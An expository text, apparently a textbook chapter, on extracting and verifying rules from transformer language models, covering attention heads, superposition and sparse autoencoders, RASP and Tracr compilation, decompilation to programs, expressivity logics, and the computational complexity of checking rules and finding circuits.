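A recurrent network has to carry everything it needs from one step to the next. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, can take information directly from any earlier position. Rules for a transformer therefore have to state which positions the network reads and what it takes from them.

### Attention and the residual stream

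A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. Each position has a vector called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares it to a shared memory, because every layer reads from it and adds to it without overwriting it.

Two kinds of layer alternate. MLP layers work on one position at a time, and researchers usually call their hidden units neurons. Attention layers move information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. If xᵢ is the vector at position i, a head computes its output at position t in three steps:

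score(t, i) = (W_Q xₜ) · (W_K xᵢ), for every position i up to t

a(t, i) = e^score(t, i) / Σⱼ e^score(t, j)

yₜ = Σᵢ a(t, i) W_V xᵢ

The second step, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine where the information comes from, and the value matrix, W_V, determines what the head passes on.

### Neurons or learned features as propositions

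A rule about a transformer needs conditions that can be true or false, such as whether a neuron is active. But Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, because many respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a vision model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping patterns. For example, three concepts can share two units if their patterns are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first pattern's inner product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. If only one concept is present at a time, a later ReLU unit that computes the inner product with the first pattern is on for the first concept and off for the other two. But the first shared unit has a nonzero value for all three concepts,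 so its activation has no simple meaning as the antecedent of a rule.

Sparse autoencoders try to separate such patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a vector x as a weighted sum,

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

The vectors dⱼ are called features. Their activations fⱼ(x) are never negative, and training penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once. A feature can then serve as a proposition that is true when its activation is above zero. However, rules about features leave out whatever the autoencoder's approximation misses.

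*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence for superposition. In their best-known example, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, but no later neuron reads that combination back out. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The estimate depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. For example, one neuron grew during training from detecting "iy" to detecting "diy" and then "do it yourself", which Cammarata counts as related.

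*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of a different Qwen model, found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles.

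A neuron's output may be easier to interpret than its inputs, because whenever the neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that promotes the token "John" for questions about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. This behavior can be written as two rules with the same consequent, like the two rules for "danger" in the KBANN example. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

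Rules can be long even when the neurons in them are easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, but controlling whether a verb agrees with its subject still took about 100 neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the increase in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

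The disagreement is partly about what counts as one concept, which measurements alone can't settle. Neurons have an advantage for rule extraction because they are part of the network. Features may give shorter rules, but someone using them also has to check how well the autoencoder represents the network.

### Rewriting an attention head as rules

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) used features as propositions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head and looked for the features in the head's input that activate each output feature.

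Replacing xₜ and xᵢ in the score with their features, and ignoring the approximation error, gives a sum over pairs:

score(t, i) = Σ f_q(xₜ) f_k(xᵢ) A(q, k)

Here q is a feature at the current position, k is a feature at position i, and A(q, k) is the attention score of the pair, which depends only on the head's weights and the two feature vectors. The activation of an output feature u becomes

ReLU(Σᵢ a(t, i) Σ_k f_k(xᵢ) V(k)),

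where the value score V(k) measures how strongly k promotes u. A feature therefore activates u if it attracts attention and has a positive value score.

Suppose u means "the next word is English" and the current word is "speaks". Here are some invented scores, with every input feature having an activation of 1 when it is present:

| Earlier word | Attention score with "speaks" | Value score for "English" |
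|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 2 | 1 |
| Montreal | 3 | −0.5 |
| any other word | 0 | 0 |

Before softmax divides by the total, Toronto has a weight of e² = 7.39, Montreal has e³ = 20.09 and every other word has 1. With three other words in the text, including "speaks" itself, the results are:

| Cities in the text | Weight on Toronto | Weight on Montreal | Sum before ReLU | "English" active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
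| Toronto | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | yes |
| Montreal | 0 | 0.87 | −0.44 | no |
| Toronto, Montreal | 0.24 | 0.66 | −0.09 | no |
| Toronto twice, Montreal | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.13 | yes |

The first row illustrates a **skip-gram rule**, "Toronto … speaks → English", in which any words may come between "Toronto" and "speaks". The third row illustrates an **absence rule**, in which the feature is active only if Montreal is absent. The last row shows that the absence rule is really a **counting rule**, because a second mention of Toronto outweighs Montreal.

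One inequality covers all four rows. Softmax divides everything by the same positive total, which can't change the sign, so "English" is active exactly when

7.39 × (mentions of Toronto) > 10.04 × (mentions of Montreal).

This is a threshold unit whose inputs are counts instead of true-or-false values. A list of skip-gram rules would get the third row wrong.

### Testing the rules on GPT-2 small

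Friedman and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. The autoencoder for the input has 24,576 features, which gives about 604 million possible pairs for each output feature. They therefore kept the 100 keys with the highest value scores, found the 100 queries with the highest attention scores for each, and ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways:

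- **Weight-based ranking** multiplies a pair's attention score by its value score.
- **Gradient-based ranking** measures, on a small set of examples, how much the output feature's activation would change if the pair's attention score changed slightly.

The extracted rule is a disjunction. It predicts that the output feature is active if the text contains at least one of the chosen pairs.

They sampled 100 output features from each head and collected activations on 50,000 sequences of 64 tokens. For each feature, they took the 100 text prefixes with the highest activations and 100 random prefixes with an activation of zero (the appendix gives 150 of each). They measured precision, the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall, the share of real activations that the rules predict.

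Around 100 skip-gram rules could describe most features well. Gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer pairs but had lower precision. Part of the difference in precision may come from the scoring, because a rule that never predicts an activation gets a precision of 1. In higher layers, the rules needed more pairs and were still less accurate. They are also harder to read, because their input features depend on earlier layers and need explanations of their own. In the first layer, input features correspond to tokens, so a rule can be as simple as "If … then".

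This test is easier than testing on ordinary text in two ways. First, it leaves out weak activations, where it is harder to tell whether a feature is active. Second, random prefixes rarely resemble the ones that activate the feature, so the rules have few chances to fire wrongly. Suppose a rule finds 90% of activations and wrongly fires on 5% of inactive cases. In a balanced test, its precision is 95%. If the feature is active on only 1% of ordinary tokens, its precision falls to 15% with the same error rates.

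Failing to find absence rules also makes little difference to the result of such a test. To find these rules, Friedman and colleagues took each feature's best pair and looked for a distractor, a key with a higher attention score and a negative value score. Their appendix shows that distractors are more common in higher layers. For the first layer, the paper reports distractors for over a quarter of features in one place and over a third in another. But only 5% to 25% of the examples that contain a skip-gram pattern also contain its distractor.

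The distractors do affect the network. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", but not if "twitter" appears. The value score of "twitter" is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" seems to suppress the feature mainly by drawing attention away. When the researchers added one to four copies of a distractor to the start of texts, the activation of first-layer features fell as the number of copies increased. They also found a few counting rules, including one for a feature that responds more strongly when "games" appears several times.

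The method assumes that the features that attract attention also determine the head's output, which isn't always true. A head could select the previous word by its position and then pass on that word's meaning, and a search for features with both high attention and high value scores could miss such a rule.

### Describing heads with ordinary programs

A rule such as "attend to the subject of the sentence" is awkward to write as a list of feature pairs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used Python programs instead. They showed a language model examples of a head's strongest attention weights and asked it to write a function that predicts all the weights from the text alone. The function could use standard tools for grammatical analysis, and the language model could revise it once.

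They compared the predicted and real weights for each token, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the similarity is (0.7 + 0)/(1 + 0.3), or 54%. They wrote a program for each of the 1,664 heads in four models, then chose the best program for each head from the whole library. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program had been written for a different head. The main text gives an average similarity of 69% for GPT-2 and 74% for TinyLlama, but the appendix gives 61% and 67%.

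Hayes and colleagues also replaced the heads' attention weights in the running networks with the programs. They report that replacing up to 30% or 40% of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy on question-answering tests. Using programs from the wrong category raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by over 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced.

But on the question-answering tests, deleting the same heads gave nearly the same results as the programs did, until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Many of the best-fitting programs put most of the attention on the first token, and heads that do this often contribute little. Text prediction gives stronger evidence for the programs, which did better there than deletion at every level in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. Still, a program explains only where a head takes information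 from, since the original value matrix determines what the head passes on.

### RASP and Tracr: compiling programs into weights

KBANN compiled propositional rules into a feedforward network. For transformers, the source language is usually RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the text. The basic variables are the tokens and their positions, and there are two ways to make new ones:

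- An **elementwise operation** computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP layer does.
- **Select and aggregate** work together like an attention head. Select compares positions and marks which ones to use, and aggregate averages a variable over the marked positions.

This program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

1. is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0
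2. previous = select every position up to the current one
3. fraction = aggregate is_x over previous

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| fraction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns such programs into the weights of a standard transformer without layer normalization, a step that rescales the residual stream. It works in six steps:

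1. Draw a graph of how the variables depend on one another.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Translate each elementwise operation into an MLP block and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that every variable is ready before another block needs it.
5. Give each variable its own part of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others.
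6. Combine the blocks into weight matrices.

The compiled network for the example has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds is_x, and one holds the fraction. The MLP block computes is_x, and the attention head averages it.

Select marks each position as either in or out, but softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so attention only approximates select. As in KBANN, large weights make the approximation better. If one position out of 100 has a score of 10 and the rest have 0, it receives 99.6% of the attention. If its score is 4, it receives only 36%.

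Researchers can use a compiled network to check whether an interpretability method gives the right explanation, because they know the program it was compiled from. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections of programs for such tests, one of 121 and one of 86. But each variable in a compiled network has its own dimensions, which makes it easier to find than in most trained networks. Lindner and colleagues therefore trained a projection to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in superposition. Superposition can therefore occur when a network has too few dimensions, whether or not it explains the neurons that Cammarata studied.

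### Training transformers that convert into rules

In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced Transformer Programs, which work in the opposite direction to Tracr. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* explains, training can only produce weights that correspond to a valid RASP program. Variables take values from a fixed set of categories, and attention either selects a position or doesn't. One can therefore convert the trained network into a program without approximation. However, the method needs a special architecture trained from scratch, so it can't explain an existing model.

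*Weights to Code* (2026) takes a similar approach with a "Discrete Transformer". By default, its extraction procedure recognizes heads that copy from a fixed distance or find the largest or smallest value in a window. Two test tasks instead required looking up a value by its key and averaging all the values so far. After the researchers added suitable operations, the extracted programs had typical errors of about 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.0003. As with RuleNet's templates, extraction works very well once someone has supplied the right forms.

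A less restrictive approach changes only the last part of the network. Sawant and Krejčí describe NeSyViT, a method for vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches. It adds a sparse concept layer whose units are meant to stand for visible things such as a bed or a stove. One training loss keeps most of these units inactive, another pushes their activations towards on-or-off values, and a third gives images of the same class similar activations. The FOLD-SE-M algorithm then learns a logic program from the on-or-off values, with rules such as "kitchen if stove and not bed".

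The second loss helps satisfy MofN's assumption that units are nearly on or off. But NeSyViT labels the units after training, so someone still has to check that the labels fit. The rules also start at the concept layer, so they don't explain how the transformer recognizes a stove.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers trained in the usual way. Their method first translates the whole network into a version of RASP that uses softmax attention, then looks for a small part of the program that behaves the same.

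The translation keeps tokens and positions separate. In the first layer, a head's score splits into four parts, one for each pairing of the token or position at one place with the token or position at another. The matrices in the program therefore have readable rows and columns, such as "current token" and "earlier token". Huang and colleagues proved that the translation is exact if a linear operation can replace each layer normalization, which they found was usually possible for the networks that interested them.

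However, the program has a separate variable for each route that information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the network's depth. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network yielded a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network yielded one of 16,201,616 lines.

To shorten the program, the method trains a gate for each part and removes the parts that have little effect on the output. It then tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "the two tokens are equal". For both networks that find the most frequent character, the program shrank to the same three lines, which count the characters and choose the most common. Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if every token the program predicted matched the network's on at least 90% of inputs.

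They trained the networks on strings of fewer than 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150:

| Tasks | Worked on longer strings? | Number of tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | no | 3 | 0 |

One of the extracted programs recognizes balanced brackets up to four levels deep. It computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers so far, then compares them:

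- An opening bracket may come next if opening − closing < 4 × start.
- A closing bracket may come next if opening > closing.
- The string may end if opening = closing.

After "(()", the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Another opening or closing bracket may follow, but the string can't end. Because every string has exactly one start marker, comparing the shares is the same as comparing the counts at any string length. This is a counting rule like the one for Toronto and Montreal, and it helps explain why the network also works on longer strings.

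A program for copying strings without repeated tokens uses two attention heads. The first records the previous token at each position. The second finds the position whose recorded token matches the current token and outputs the token at that position. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in large language models.

The pattern in the table supports the idea that networks generalize to longer inputs when they have learned a short program. But a failed decompilation doesn't prove that no short program exists. Decompilation worked on the networks for brackets with depth limits of two, four and twelve, but failed on the one for depth three because its layer normalization could not be made linear. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple RASP program, though it may contain such programs for particular tasks.

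### Logics that describe transformers

Other results concern what a transformer could compute with any choice of weights, which depends on how precisely it stores numbers. In a log-precision transformer, the number of bits per value grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to store a count of the tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that first-order logic with majority quantifiers can express every log-precision transformer. Besides "for all positions" and "for some position", this logic has "for most positions", so it can state that most tokens in a string are "a". d'Avila Garcez and Odense list transformers and this logic as equivalent, which would also require every sentence of the logic to have a matching transformer. Huang and colleagues report only that the logic can express the transformers. They add that such translations usually produce a formula for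 each dimension of the residual stream, and a single dimension may have no clear meaning.

Huang and colleagues proved an exact match for a narrower class. C-RASP is a version of RASP whose programs produce only counts and true-or-false values. It has the same power as their own programs under three conditions:

- The programs don't use positions.
- They round the result of every operation to a fixed number of bits.
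- Each entry in their attention and output matrices is the logarithm of a positive rational number, or minus infinity.

The last condition makes each attention weight a ratio of counts. For example, if "a" has a score of log 2 and every other token has a score of 0, each "a" counts twice. Rounding preserves only which interval the ratio falls in, and the program can determine that by comparing counts. C-RASP can express strictly less than first-order logic with majority quantifiers.

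Rounding inside the attention calculation is a stronger restriction. If a network stores numbers in steps of 1/256 and spreads attention equally over 1,000 tokens, each token's share rounds to zero. Li and Cotterell showed in 2025 that transformers with fixed precision, soft attention and no information about positions have the same expressive power as a small fragment of temporal logic. The fragment's only temporal operator means "at some earlier position", so it can express that an "a" has occurred but not how many times.

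Yang, Chiang and Angluin studied transformers in which each head takes its information from a single position. They proved in 2024 that, when heads can only use positions on one side of the current position, these transformers recognize exactly the star-free languages, which are those definable in first-order logic using the order of positions. Such transformers therefore can't recognize the language of strings with an even number of 1s, although a two-state machine can.

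## Checking extracted rules, and the limits of size and computation

Most extraction methods give rules that only approximate the network, so anyone who wants to rely on the rules has to check them. The fastest checks compare the outputs of the rules and the network on the same data, which is often enough to reject a set of rules. Checks that cover every possible input can take far longer.

### Fidelity on three kinds of data

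The alarm unit from the comparison of accuracy and fidelity sounds for smoke alone, although it should wait for two sensors. Suppose an extraction method returns "alarm if 2 of {smoke, heat, gas}", which differs from the unit only when there is smoke and nothing else. With some invented readings, the rule's fidelity might look like this:

| Test data | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1,000 new readings from the same building, 2 of them with smoke alone | 99.8% |
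| 1,000 readings from a kitchen, 100 of them with smoke alone | 90% |
| Only the readings that the network gets wrong | 0% |

The new readings from the same building are held-out data, used in neither training nor extraction. The kitchen readings are shifted data, in which the same inputs occur in different proportions. The network's errors need a separate test because rules with high overall fidelity can still miss most of them, as MofN's promoter rules did. Two errors are too few for a reliable estimate, so one may have to deliberately collect more.

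Rules that agree with the network on every input in a sample may still disagree with it on other inputs. If the rules and the network disagree on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. So if 1,000 random inputs show no disagreement, one can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.3%. Lowering this limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 random inputs with no disagreement.

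This limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. A network with 20 true-or-false inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations, and 0.3% of them is about 3,100. Someone trying to make the rule fail can search for those 3,100 directly. For instance, the counterexample search of Weiss and colleagues took seconds to find invalid email addresses that random testing had missed.

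### Conflicts, gaps and retraining

The next check is consistency, meaning that no two rules give different answers for the same input. "Alarm if smoke and heat" conflicts with "no alarm if heat and test mode" when all three conditions hold. Two plain conjunctions with different conclusions conflict on some input unless one requires something the other rules out. One can therefore check consistency by comparing the rules in pairs, and 1,000 rules have only 499,500 pairs.

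A set of rules is exhaustive if it covers every input. For example, the rules "alarm if smoke" and "no alarm if not smoke and not heat" don't cover heat without smoke. It is easy to count the uncovered cases in a dataset, but hard to prove that the rules cover every possible input, even if each rule is a plain conjunction. A default answer covers the remaining inputs, but its fidelity needs testing like that of any other rule. A decision tree has neither conflicts nor gaps, because every input follows exactly one path.

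The last of these checks is stability. To test it, one retrains the network from different initial weights, extracts the rules again, and compares the two sets by their answers, since differently worded rules can be equivalent. If smoke and heat always occur together in the training data, one network may yield "alarm if smoke" and the next "alarm if heat". Both rules fit the data perfectly, and the difference shows that the data give no reason to prefer either one. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle call this kind of stability "consistency", a word that other papers may use differently.

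A single network can also have several explanations. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks to compute logic gates. They then counted the parts of each network that could do the task perfectly on their own, and the ways of interpreting each part as a logical calculation. They often found several equally good answers, even though the search skipped any part that left out less than 30% of the network. A rule that matches a network's outputs therefore may not describe how the network produces them.

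### Proving that a rule always holds

Formal verification tests a rule by proof over all inputs instead of on a sample. To verify "if smoke and heat, then alarm", a program searches for an input with smoke and heat for which the network does not output an alarm. It either finds one, which refutes the rule, or proves that none exists.

Complexity theory describes how hard such searches are. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. "Is there an input that breaks this rule?" is in NP, because the input is the certificate. In co-NP, the "no" answers have such certificates, as with "does this rule hold for every input?". The hardest problems in each class are called complete. A polynomial-time algorithm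 for one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for the whole class, and most researchers believe that none exists.

Rule mapping itself explains why verification is hard. Take the formula

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C).

A network can represent the formula with one unit for each bracket and an output unit that is active only when all three bracket units are active. The rule "the output is never active" holds exactly when no choice of A, B and C satisfies the formula. The rule fails here because the formula is satisfied when A and C are true and B is false. A fast method for checking such rules could also quickly decide whether a given formula can be satisfied, which is the best-known NP-complete problem.

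The same construction shows that the shortest rules are hard to find. Golea (1996), in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, showed that extracting the smallest disjunctive normal form from a trained network is hard in the worst case. The smallest description of a network that is never active is "never", so a method that always found the smallest description would also decide whether the network can ever be active.

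ReLU networks raise a further difficulty because their inputs are real numbers, so a counterexample might need infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that an early proof had overlooked this. They instead use a list of which ReLU units are on as the certificate. Once this list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly find a suitable input if one exists. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, though the work can double with each extra unit. But the problem is NP-complete even with only one hidden layer and one output.

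Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, applied this kind of analysis to extracted rules, for ReLU networks and for step networks whose weights and biases are −1, 0 or 1. The results for ReLU networks are:

| Conditions in the rules | Does a rule hold in a given network? | Are the rules consistent? | Are they exhaustive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges of single inputs, weighted sums, or M-of-N | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
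| Monotonicity, such as "more smoke never lowers the output" | co-NP-complete | always | never |

Checking a rule is co-NP-complete for the step networks too. "Co-NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in co-NP. Wurm calls rules consistent if some network obeys them all, and exhaustive if they leave at most one possible output for each input. These definitions differ slightly from those above. Monotonicity rules are always consistent because a network with a constant output obeys them all. They are never exhaustive because networks with different constant outputs all obey them.

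Checking rules for consistency is computationally hard when their conditions are complicated. Wurm's proof combines the rule "the output is always 0" with the rule "the output is 1 wherever this formula is true", which conflict exactly when the formula can be satisfied. If every condition is a plain conjunction and every conclusion is a class, comparing the rules in pairs avoids the problem.

Wurm also proved that if a finite set of such range, weighted-sum or M-of-N rules is consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network, the network's output must be constant. For example, if a network computes max(0, x), one rule could be that the output is between 0.3 and 0.4 when x is. Narrower ranges would describe the network more closely, but some slightly different network would always fit the same rules. This limit applies when the rules must determine the exact output value and their conclusions don't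 mention the inputs. Finitely many rules can determine a class exactly, as the decision tree for the ReLU alarm network did.

Thrun used validity interval analysis to prove rules about networks in the 1990s, although Wurm later wrote that nobody had yet tried to verify extracted rules.

### Questions about single decisions

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard it is to answer questions about different models with true-or-false inputs. The decision diagrams in their comparison include decision trees, and "single unit" means a threshold unit with no hidden layer:

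| Question about a decision | Decision diagram | Single unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these input values guarantee it? | polynomial | polynomial | co-NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of values that guarantees it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other inputs give "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

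A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is thought to be hard even for someone who can solve NP problems instantly. #P, the counting version of NP, is thought to be harder still.

Checking whether certain input values guarantee a decision is the same as checking a rule with a single conjunction, so verification is hard even for the simplest rules. For a single unit, however, it only requires adding up the weights under the least favorable values of the other inputs. Gallant's routine for justifying a conclusion did this, and adding the largest weights first also gives the smallest set of values that guarantees the conclusion.

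The path to a leaf in a decision tree may include tests that aren't needed to determine the output. Finding the smallest set of input values that is enough to determine the output is NP-complete, even for a tree.

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) showed in *Hard to Explain* that ignoring unrealistic inputs generally doesn't make these questions easier for neural networks in the worst case, because the main difficulty is analysing the network itself.

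### Finding the part of a network that matters

Before writing rules for a large network, a researcher may look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a given behaviour on its own. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that deciding whether a circuit of a given size exists is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs. The problem remains hard for shallow networks and under the kinds of approximation they studied.

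They also found that a quasi-minimal circuit is easier to find. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one unit whose removal breaks it, but may include any number of useless units. For a single input, researchers can find one by removing units in a fixed order until the behaviour changes. A binary search for that point needs only about ten tests for 1,000 units.

An example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how much "minimal" can vary. Six components produce the values below, and the output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

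- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ and v₃ = x₁
- v₄ and v₅ = 1 if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1
- v₆ = 0

The whole network simply outputs x₂, and each of these circuits does the same:

| Circuit | In what sense it is minimal |
|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | removing some component, such as v₁, breaks it |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | removing any one component breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together doesn't |
| v₂, v₄ | removing any component or group of components breaks it |
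| v₁ | no smaller circuit works |

Rules written for the circuit v₂, v₄ would describe a calculation with x₁, although the output never depends on x₁. According to Adolfi and colleagues, a popular search method that removes one component at a time is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They suggest this is why the circuits it finds often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

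### What the hardness results mean in practice

A worst-case result rules out an algorithm that is fast on every network, assuming P and NP differ, but it doesn't show that a particular trained network is hard to check. Barceló and colleagues call for a finer analysis of what makes models hard to interpret in practice. Adolfi and colleagues consider it possible that trained networks have helpful structure, but think the evidence so far suggests they don't.

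Hadad and colleagues showed that proofs are possible for small image networks. They placed the whole network and a candidate circuit side by side, gave both the same input, and asked a verifier whether their outputs could ever differ by more than a set tolerance. The input could vary continuously within a small neighbourhood of each chosen image. Their algorithm removed a component only if the verifier proved that the outputs would stay close. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with a test on sampled inputs instead:

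| Images | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time, sampled | Time, proved | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% |
| MNIST digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% |

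Sizes are in neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. All the proved circuits hold throughout the neighbourhood, as the method requires. The guarantee made the circuits only slightly larger but took thousands of times longer to obtain. On every dataset, more than half of the sampled circuits failed, which is strong evidence against trusting agreement on a few points. Extracted rules could be tested in a similar way, because one can compile them into a second network. But Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the largest models.

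Another option is to ask an easier question. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, looked for a set of features that usually determines a model's answer across a fixed dataset. Suppose the dataset has four cases, all with smoke:

| Heat | Test mode | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |
| no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |

To explain the first case, we might keep only its smoke value. Three of the four cases with smoke have the same answer, or 75%. If we also keep its heat value, only one of two does, or 50%. Adding a feature can therefore make an explanation worse, which makes it hard to search for a good one. Averaged over all four cases, though, the agreement rises from 62.5% to 75%. Bassan and colleagues proved that this average never falls when a feature is added. We can therefore start with all the features and remove them one at a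 time to get an explanation with no unnecessary feature. This takes polynomial time even for neural networks, while the same task for a single decision is NP-hard. However, the guarantee covers only the cases in the dataset.

A good explanation can also reduce the computation a proof needs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) measures how well an explanation captures part of a network by how few steps it takes to bound what that part does on all inputs. Ideally, the number of steps would grow only in proportion to the number of weights, with no need to run the network on every input.

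### When the rules are too long

Even a correct set of rules may be too long to use, and its length depends on the rule language. This table compares two functions of 20 true-or-false inputs:

| Rule language | At least 11 of 20 are true | An odd number of the 20 are true |
|---|---|---|
| Plain conjunctions joined by "or" | 167,960 conjunctions | 524,288 conjunctions |
| M-of-N rules | 1 rule | 10 rules |
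| Rules with intermediate conclusions | 209 rules | 38 rules |
| Finite-state machine that reads the inputs in order | 12 states | 2 states |

The rule "at least 11 of 20" needs one conjunction for each way of choosing 11 inputs from 20. The odd-number function, parity, needs more because changing any single input changes the answer. Each conjunction must therefore mention all 20 inputs and covers only one case, and half of the 1,048,576 cases need their own conjunction.

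In the M-of-N language, parity takes ten rules of the form "at least 1 but not at least 2", "at least 3 but not at least 4", and so on. With intermediate conclusions, one can track whether the count so far is odd. Each input after the first needs two rules:

- odd after k if odd after k − 1 and not input k
- odd after k if input k and not odd after k − 1

If an extraction method returns thousands of rules, the network may be complicated or the rule language may be wrong for it. Trying a second language is the obvious way to find out.

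No language can describe every function briefly. There are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 true-or-false inputs, and far fewer short descriptions, so most functions need a description of about a million bits in any language. A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each can't compute most of these functions, because its weights describe the function it computes in only 32,000 bits, though even a description that short may be unreadable to people.

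### Whether people understand the rules

Researchers usually assume that shorter rules are easier to understand, but few have tested this. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 papers and found that human studies were scarce.

Lage, Chen and colleagues, in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested people on decision sets, collections of if-then rules. Participants had to work out a model's answer, check a suggested answer, or judge whether a change to the input would affect it. Newly defined concepts affected their performance more than repeated variables did. In the parity example, intermediate conclusions reduce 524,288 conjunctions to 38 rules, but each intermediate conclusion is a new concept that the reader has to keep track of, so the shortest set of rules may not be the easiest to follow.

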